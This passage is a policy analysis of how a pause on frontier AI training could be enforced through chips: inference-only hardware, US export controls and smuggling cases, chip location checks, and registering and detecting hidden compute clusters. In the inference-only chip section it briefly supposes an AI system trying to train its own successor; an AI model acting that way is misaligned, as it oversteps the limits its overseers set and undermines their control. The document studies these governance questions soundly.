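An embargo can cut China off from foreign chips and chipmaking machines, but not from chips made in Chinese factories. Huawei and Alibaba already design their own chips. Fithian told Nautilus that China has come closer than any other country to having the whole supply chain within its borders, but is still not very close. It can build the second-best type of lithography machine, but needs other components from abroad.

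Older lithography machines can print fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes the same layer several times. This takes longer and ruins more chips, so the factory produces fewer usable ones. How many chips would matter depends on their use. Suppose Chinese factories could make 100,000 AI chips a year, each half as fast as those that trained GPT-6 Astra. China would then need at least two years of production to match the 100,000 or more chips that trained Astra, even if it used none for inference.

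These figures are illustrative, and better algorithms would make a small domestic industry more useful over time. If the computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, matching Astra after two years would take about 11,000 of the original chips, or 22,000 of the slower Chinese ones. At that rate, an embargo on an unwilling China would delay it from matching today's most advanced AI by a few years at most, though going beyond that level would take longer.

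Fithian thinks other countries could slow a determined superpower a lot, but would find it much harder to impose a pause than to agree on one. China could also retaliate, since it is the largest refiner of rare earths, which Mint counts among the inputs that come from only a few countries. If China joined, Article VI would apply to its chip factories as it would to TSMC's. The Chinese government would have to let foreign inspectors into an industry it has built up to avoid depending on foreigners.

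### The hardwired pause

Under the "hardwired pause", manufacturers would switch from training-capable chips, such as Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, to inference-only ones for about ten years. Holliday describes the plan in Nautilus as a template that governments could adapt.

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. During inference, a chip passes the user's input through the model's weights, layer by layer, and leaves the weights unchanged. Training begins the same way, but the chip then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights. Large training runs also need fast connections between GPUs. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every GPU in a run has to share its results with every other before the next step can begin.

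A designer could exploit the differences between training and inference by leaving out operations needed for the backward pass, making the weights impossible to change, or slowing the links between chips. Holliday says inference-only chips would restrict the operations needed for training, and could run only approved models that had passed safety standards. The restriction would apply equally to a human engineer and to an AI system trying to train its own successor.

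The Toronto company Taalas already makes one such chip, the HC1, which has the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, permanently etched into it. According to AI Central, Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. No independent tests had confirmed this. The HC1 needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging, so a government could stop production of both for AI and still allow chips like it.

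Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights, and a frontier model may have a trillion, which would fill 125 chips at the same density. A buyer would also have to throw the chips away when a better model came out, which is why few people want them now. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint that a pause would remove this drawback, since a chip made for today's best model would stay useful for years.

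Other inference chips would be harder to restrict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only manufacturing as medium and expects it to take one to four years. Engineers could probably repurpose some existing inference chips for training without much effort, and the paper cites a demonstration with Amazon's Inferentia. A credible inference-only chip would have to be deliberately bad at training and remain so even if well-funded engineers tried to get around its limits. Designs that perform operations in a fixed order may already come close to this.

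The chip industry is instead splitting the work of running a model between two types of chip. A model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of parallel arithmetic, and then generates its answer one token at a time. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia and AMD now pair GPUs for the prompt with specialised chips for the answer. Those GPUs can also train models, so an inference-only datacenter of this kind would need a new chip for processing prompts. Even the HC1 has some rewritable memory, which can hold small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Regulators would have to decide how much adjustment to allow.

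#### Replacing the chips already in use

Until enough inference-only chips were available, the world would depend on its existing stock of training-capable chips. Under the plan, governments would register the vast majority of these and check that nobody used them for prohibited training. As inference-only chips replaced them, governments would phase out the older chips so that no country could use them to restart the race. This would give a longer warning period than the MIRI draft, which keeps existing chips in service.

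The plan also allows internationally governed research centres, which Eichengreen and colleagues call scientific preserves. Researchers there could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. This exception would let some useful science continue, but it would also keep people practised in building and operating the banned hardware, so a state that took over a centre would gain a head start.

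#### Whether the pause could last ten years

In Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues say the pause could continue for a decade or more, for two main reasons. First, training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and anyone cheating would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else. Second, each government would know that it had to keep dealing with the others, and that it could lose more from the agreement collapsing than it gained by cheating. They add that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

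The outcome could depend on how fast the computation needed for training falls. If it fell threefold every year, about 410 chips could repeat Astra's training after five years, in the same four to six months that 100,000 chips took. After ten years, the same calculation gives two chips, but this extrapolates the trend far beyond what anyone has observed. If the computation needed fell 1.7 times every year, repeating the training would take about 7,000 chips after five years and 500 after ten. A run ten times the size of Astra's would need ten times as many chips in each case.

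A fleet of 500 chips might well escape detection. Efficiency gains might slow during a pause because researchers could no longer test ideas in large training runs, but nobody knows by how much. The ten-year estimate is therefore plausible only if efficiency improves much more slowly than it has so far, or if governments restrict research as well as hardware.

Inference could also replace some training. In an example from *Beyond Training* (2026), a model trained with a hundredth of the computation reaches the same ability by making many attempts at each problem or reasoning for longer. Cheap, fast inference chips would make this more attractive. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference that serves customers from inference that forms part of a laboratory's training programme. A developer might generate practice answers on inference-only chips and need training-capable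 chips only to update the weights. An approved model might also help people find better algorithms, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says inspectors would have to ensure nobody used monitored chips for this.

None of this would let an inference-only chip train a frontier model, but it would reduce the number of other chips a cheat needed. The switch would therefore work best alongside limits on what approved models may do.

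Another objection is that if nobody may train a new frontier model, the companies that own the approved ones face no new competitors. Eichengreen and colleagues admit that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI want to shape regulation and could use it to prevent competition (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026).

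### What chipmakers would lose

A chipmaker's direct revenue loss is the number of chips it can no longer sell multiplied by their price. At $30,000 per H100, it would lose $3 billion on 100,000 unsold chips and $30 billion on a million. TSMC, the memory makers and the server assemblers each receive part of the final sale price, so adding their lost revenue would count the same money twice.

A total ban would eliminate this revenue, while a rule that allowed sales among Parties would eliminate only sales to non-Parties. A switch to inference-only chips would mostly move revenue between companies. TSMC could keep making processors, but memory makers would lose revenue if buyers chose chips like the HC1. Nvidia would have to replace its main product, although in December 2025 it paid $20 billion for the inference business of Groq, a designer of specialised inference chips.

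Investors have already reacted to much milder proposals. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei and other executives had called for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, AMD's 4 per cent and Intel's 6 per cent. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no material slowdown in growth, because AI companies could keep serving customers with current models. His reasoning applies to a pause in training but not to a ban on sales, under which chip buyers could use their existing chips but could not order more.

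### Bans on new datacenters

A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would restrict the buildings that house the chips. It would ban the construction of additional AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the bill. Congress could pass such a law without the agreement of any other government.

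ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide prohibition of superintelligence, opposes a ban on new datacenters in the United States alone. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, gives the group's reasons. American companies could build abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese companies could carry on as before. AI companies could also keep using their existing datacenters and spend the money they saved on better algorithms.

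To show how much algorithms can contribute, Leahy and Alfour cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. This nearly 600-fold fall in cost reflects cheaper computing as well as better algorithms.

Some critics of a domestic ban call it unilateral disarmament, because the United States would give up the military, scientific and economic uses of AI and the chips behind it in the hope that China would follow. They think a country could reasonably ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it. But they think it reasonable to give up the means to build superintelligence only if other countries do the same.

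Their point about relocation is convincing against a ban that covers only buildings. The export provision in the Sanders bill could weaken that point if it stopped American companies from sending chips to new sites abroad. Their point about algorithms also applies to a ban on chips, since companies would have the same incentive. But a ban on chip production would reach much further than a ban on American construction. If Virginia stopped approving datacenters, developers could install the same chips in Abu Dhabi, but a halt to AI chip production at TSMC would cause a shortage in almost every country.

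Leahy and Alfour instead propose an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so no country would have to stop first. Members would monitor one another and could impose export controls on countries that built datacenters above a certain size, or sanctions for other violations. But factories would keep making chips that can train AI while governments waited for enough signatures, and inspectors would later have to find those chips.

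## What US export controls show about enforcing a sales ban

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to obtain a licence before they export advanced AI chips to China. This is the closest thing to a real test of a sales ban, but the American government's aim is to gain an advantage over China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the rules, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The rules don't limit how many chips American companies can buy. They could therefore achieve their aim even if the world's stock of AI chips kept growing, whereas a general ban would have to stop that growth.

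### Four years of changing limits

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so could legally be sold in China. These redesigned chips were still good enough for training that a general stop would forbid. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, a run about three times as large as the MIRI draft would permit.

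In October 2023, the Bureau replaced its test of connection speed with a test of performance density, or computing power relative to the chip's size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the Bureau also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop middlemen from passing chips on to China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. In December 2024, the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

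The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, China and other countries under American arms embargoes had none, and dozens of countries in between had national caps on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this system to wartime rationing. The rule came closer to a worldwide quota than any other American policy. But companies did not have to comply until May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

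The government stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to the Norwegian newspaper Dagens Næringsliv (*Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*). In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the faster H200. Officials had previously refused such sales by default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they began judging each application on its merits, with a cap on volume and checks on the customer.

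A government that can grant exceptions to its own chip ban can undo the ban much faster than smugglers can. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports from licensing records that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 sales to China. If all had shipped, Chinese companies would have legally received almost nine times the 100,000 chips that Fithian estimates for GPT-6 Astra.

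### How a licence rule works

A licence rule starts with a definition of the goods. The Bureau scores chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each operation

An H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The result is the same for 8-bit operations, so a seller cannot lower the TPP by quoting a different number format. The H200 rule covers chips with TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to PRIA's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

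The Bureau then has to specify which buyers need a licence. Its most restricted group consists of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The restriction depends on the buyer's ownership as well as the chips' destination, so a firm with a Chinese parent company needs a licence even if its datacenter is in Thailand.

Officials can also put individual companies on the Entity List, and they normally refuse licences for sales to listed companies. A listed company might still buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau issued a rule covering affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended the rule from that November, according to the Federal Register (2025). It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foreign Tech Availability Rules*.

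Companies do much of the checking. Exporters have to find out who their customers are and who owns them. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced processors are controlled datacenter chips, so a designer cannot obtain them just by calling them something else. The Bureau's agents can follow up with an end-use check, a visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. They need the host government's cooperation to visit a site abroad.

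Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. These penalties deter only people who expect to be caught. Each licence application, ownership check and site visit takes staff time, so under a broader ban the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to hire more staff or check less thoroughly.

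### What prosecutions reveal about smuggling

The Commerce and Justice Departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office. The charges allege smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. At $30,000 a chip, the $300 million of servers in the Californian case would contain at most about 10,000 H100s.

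Such figures cover only the smuggling that investigators found and thought they could prove. If prosecutors are right, the true total is at least that large, but it could be many times larger. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing. The same is true of the rise in export-control penalties, which the departments claim are 18 times higher than under President Biden. Comparing sales records with the chips found at customers' sites would give a better estimate of smuggling. Some of the missing chips would be in storage or awaiting installation, so investigators would have to trace a sample to estimate how many were smuggled.

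The case of Megaspeed, a datacenter company in Singapore, shows that even an obvious lead can take a long time to pursue. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. That would buy about 150,000 H100s at $30,000 each, though some of the money would have gone on servers and other equipment. No public evidence establishes how many of these chips, if any, went to China.

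Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited the company with Singaporean police that June, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. But the Bureau did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. Officials need less evidence for a listing than for a conviction. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the Bureau cited a "significant risk" of diversion without claiming that any had occurred.

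In October 2025 the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*, and Beijing rejects them. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and US authorities have announced no charges against it. The Times's allegations about the investigation itself matter more for export controls. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of the Times's account, Commerce agents pursued the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

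The listing may also have had a gap. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the US controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, objects that the Bureau did not apply this rule specifically to Megaspeed, so the company could still buy foreign-made chips unless other controls covered them. Four days before the listing, the Bureau had introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which should at least narrow the gap.

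### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently use AI chips without smuggling them, by legally renting them in foreign datacenters. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of datacenter capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies, but this was a judgement rather than a count of rented chips, and Western companies such as Microsoft also used some of the capacity.

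On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim rule on remote access that also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a datacenter providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from the restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit covers a single site or linked sites that share work. Datacenters already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

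The threshold of 12 million equals about 757 H100s, which score 15,840 each. A Chinese company could rent that many without triggering this licence requirement. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, it could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about 15 days. The American threshold is about 47 times the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. It could hinder a Chinese competitor to OpenAI, but it is much too high to enforce a general halt.

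An exporter has to consider who will use its chips as well as who buys them. If a datacenter cannot or will not provide enough information about its users, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. This gives the exporter a reason to refuse the sale, and the government does not have to prove how the chips are used. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters or parent companies if the supplier files monthly reports.

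The Bureau's legal authority over remote access is uncertain. It had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the Bureau can impose every part of the new rule. The Bureau maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, a claim that surprised many companies. A law written to stop AI development should cover rented computing power explicitly from the start.

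### Effects on Chinese AI and chipmaking

Fithian's remark that China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone and Amodei's estimate that American models lead by only six to twelve months can both be true. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a developer with a third of the leader's computing power could match today's leading model in a year, and one with about 58 per cent could match it in six months. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so they can use more hardware than China contains.

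A short lag doesn't prove that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how long it would have been without them. Chinese companies might have caught up, or they might have stayed about as far behind for other reasons. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much computing power Chinese companies would otherwise have bought and what they would have achieved with it.

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent since the start of the Biden administration, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. He argued that the restrictions had motivated Chinese chipmakers and brought them government support. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but his argument is plausible because a company that cannot buy the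 best foreign chips has more reason to buy domestic ones.

Supporters of the controls care about China's total computing power, but Huang's figures only measure who supplies it. Chinese chipmakers could gain half of a market that had become much smaller, or sell many chips that were much slower than Nvidia's. The Chinese government might also have subsidised its chip industry without the controls. Both sides could be right if the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term and helped Chinese chipmaking in the long term.

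Washington has also left China considerable access to foreign chipmaking machines. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Restricting chips while selling the machines gives Chinese companies a reason to build a domestic chip industry and some of the equipment to do it. The MIRI draft instead sets stricter rules for machines than for chips.

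### Checking where chips are

Congress may soon require checks on where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to a prohibited country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips themselves.

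In a signal-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds over fibre, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can only delay the reply, which would make the chip seem farther away. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can extract. Otherwise, another device in Singapore could answer in its place.

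In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible, but it doesn't show that the software could withstand determined smugglers.

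The bill has weaknesses even if tracking works. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. It allowed a year for the first requirements and let the Commerce Department choose a single mechanism, which could be periodic audits. Rehman objects that a company expecting an audit could move incriminating equipment beforehand, whereas inspectors who arrived at random or at very short notice could catch it.

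According to Eastland, the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence package. The bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. The package also contains the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access.

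Location checks would make smuggling harder, but they would not reveal who was using a chip or for what. A chip could stay in Singapore and report its position accurately while being used to train a model for a company in Beijing.

### Applying the lessons to a general ban

A general ban would remove some of the present difficulties. Smugglers now get chips through a large legal trade, in which a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia can order new chips and pass them on. If factories stopped making AI chips, smugglers could move only existing ones. A treaty would also require the countries that host datacenters to help enforce the ban. Malaysia's trade minister has already said that datacenters there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

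Without a treaty, the United States relies on pressuring other countries and foreign companies. The Commerce Department could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines and then impose controls on foreign companies. This pressure works partly because few companies can make advanced chips or the machines used to produce them. It might be much less effective in enforcing a ban that US allies did not want.

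A general ban would also give more companies a reason to oppose or evade it. The present controls restrict American AI companies' Chinese rivals but leave the American companies free to buy chips. A general ban would restrict the American companies too, and some might also look for smuggled chips as prices rose. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied against the Gain AI Act, which would only have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. A ban on all sales would threaten far more of Nvidia's revenue.

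Delay would also matter more under a general stop. If the United States takes 17 months to act against a suspected smuggler, it may lose part of its lead over China. Under a general stop, 16 H100s could complete most of a prohibited training run in that time, and a larger cluster could finish one in weeks. Inspectors would need to know where chips were before a suspicious run began, because an investigation started afterwards could come too late.

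We can learn much less from US export controls about whether countries would comply with a ban they had agreed on together. China has been the target of these controls, so its efforts to evade them do not show how it would treat an agreement that also bound the United States. The US government has also not yet had to deny its own companies the chips they want.

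## Finding and registering the chips that already exist

A ban on new AI chips would not affect those already in use. By January 2026 the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which reports a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. Even if inspectors registered 99 per cent of that stock, someone who gathered the remaining 1 per cent in one place could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in less than two hours.

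*The Closing Window* rates a failure to track existing chips as difficult to reverse. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips, and some chips may be in military datacenters that no government wants to open to foreigners.

### Declaring and consolidating chips

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each Party 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Each Party must also send a register of these clusters to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. The register lists each cluster's location, its chips by type, number and serial number, and the connections between them. Parties must update it at least every 90 days.

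A Party that wants to move chips, even within its own borders, must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken or surplus chips count as working ones until the inspectorate certifies their supervised destruction. Owners may not sell parts from them without permission.

Owners could keep their chips. A large datacenter would normally stay where it is, with monitoring equipment added. Scher and colleagues would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger facilities, where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy chips, paying less for broken ones, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips voluntarily. If the United States seized chips, its constitution would require compensation.

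*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip register to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors check a country's records of uranium and plutonium against the material present. The MIRI draft's register is less complete because it leaves out sets of chips too small to count as covered clusters. Scher and colleagues don't expect many such chips to be missing once governments have catalogued the clusters.

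*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building usage controls into AI chips, favours a wider census based on chipmakers' records. It argues that governments could set a low registration threshold because a register costs little to run, and that a low threshold would make it easier to extend oversight later. If the cluster limit had to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, officials would already know where many of the newly covered chips were.

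### Counting the world's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks:

- stopping monitored chips from being used to break the rules;
- making sure that new chips enter monitored facilities;
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They think finding hidden chips will become impossible first as limits fall. Inspectors at a monitored site can cut the power if all else fails, and only a handful of factories make new AI chips, but hidden chips could be in any of a huge number of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus mostly on chips already under monitoring. If governments succeeded in tracking new chips, though, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began.

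Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips. The chips differ in speed, so the count does not convert directly into H100-equivalents. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

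Most of the register would be easy to compile. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so officials could start by asking these five companies which chips they have.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out who owns AI chips, but it does not track where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch's catalogue of large datacenters covers only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. The ownership data also leave smuggled chips out of China's total. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Epoch's sales figures presumably still count these chips under their first buyers, so the upper bound of a million hidden chips could be too low.

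### How small a site outsiders can detect

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Smaller sites are much harder to detect, mainly because they need less distinctive cooling equipment.

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower beside a building that small looks unusual in a satellite image. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container and can be cooled by air-conditioning units like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

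The 10 MW figure rests partly on a small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that identifies datacenters in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every datacenter above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a limit, because a classifier that could find half of all small datacenters would still miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show where in that range detection starts to fail.

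Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 comes from a single open-source analysis. That analysis shows that people can find sites of that size, but not that smaller ones are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

The figure could also be too optimistic. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some datacenters are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. That threshold is ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get difficult. However, Epoch has concentrated on the largest sites and has not tried to find everything.

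Deliberate concealment adds more doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be hard to hide. They think this part of the problem is under-investigated. A search that finds nothing is therefore only limited evidence that a country has no hidden sites.

More efficient chips would let a small site do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google datacenter has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. At those ratios, 10 MW would power about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 23,000 in 2028. A halt to chip production would largely prevent this increase, since a hidden site could then use only chips that already existed.

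### What an undetected cluster could do

The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach two of the proposed training limits, assuming the same speed per chip as the calculation behind the 16-chip limit. The last column gives the date by which Scher and colleagues would expect all clusters above each size to be registered (Appendix D of their paper).

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Registered by |
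|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |

Appendix D's timetable conflicts with Article V, which requires Parties to declare every covered cluster within 120 days. A finished treaty could keep only one of the two timetables. Under Article V's deadline, a cluster of 100 H100s could complete a prohibited run three days before its owner had to declare the cluster.

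The staged timetable gives priority to the clusters that could break the limit soonest, but a cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents would be due for registration by day 10 and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 56 hours. Scher and colleagues try to reduce this danger by having governments locate clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. They also acknowledge that registering clusters in stages may give states more opportunity to hide chips.

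With a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the rules forbid clusters far smaller than outsiders can reliably detect. An undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100s is more than 60 times the permitted size, but from outside it may look like an ordinary commercial building. It could exceed the training limit in 12 days, so the run might be over before an investigator got a tip about it.

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce at first. Any cluster below 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach it, which would give informants or auditors time to notice. But if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, after two years a cluster of 10,000 could train an equally capable model in about four months. The proposals with this limit also require some oversight of much smaller clusters. *A Narrow Path* would require licences for clusters from about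 100 H100s, and Aguirre would have owners report them from about 1,000, so both plans would face the same difficulty in finding undeclared sites.

A low limit still leaves a safety margin if someone breaks it. The larger worry is a hidden cluster that keeps running. Ten thousand H100s would need 1.6 to 2.6 years to match the 5 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra. With a low limit, investigators could act against such a cluster as soon as they found it, perhaps years before it had done that much training. They would have less time if better algorithms reduced the computation needed.

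### Finding what satellites miss

Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about small sites than Koopmanschap and Barten. They think clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty only below 100. This is partly because they count on the host government's help. A government searching its own territory can question technicians, send police into buildings and require owners to report their chips. These powers are much less useful to a foreign government that suspects the host government itself.

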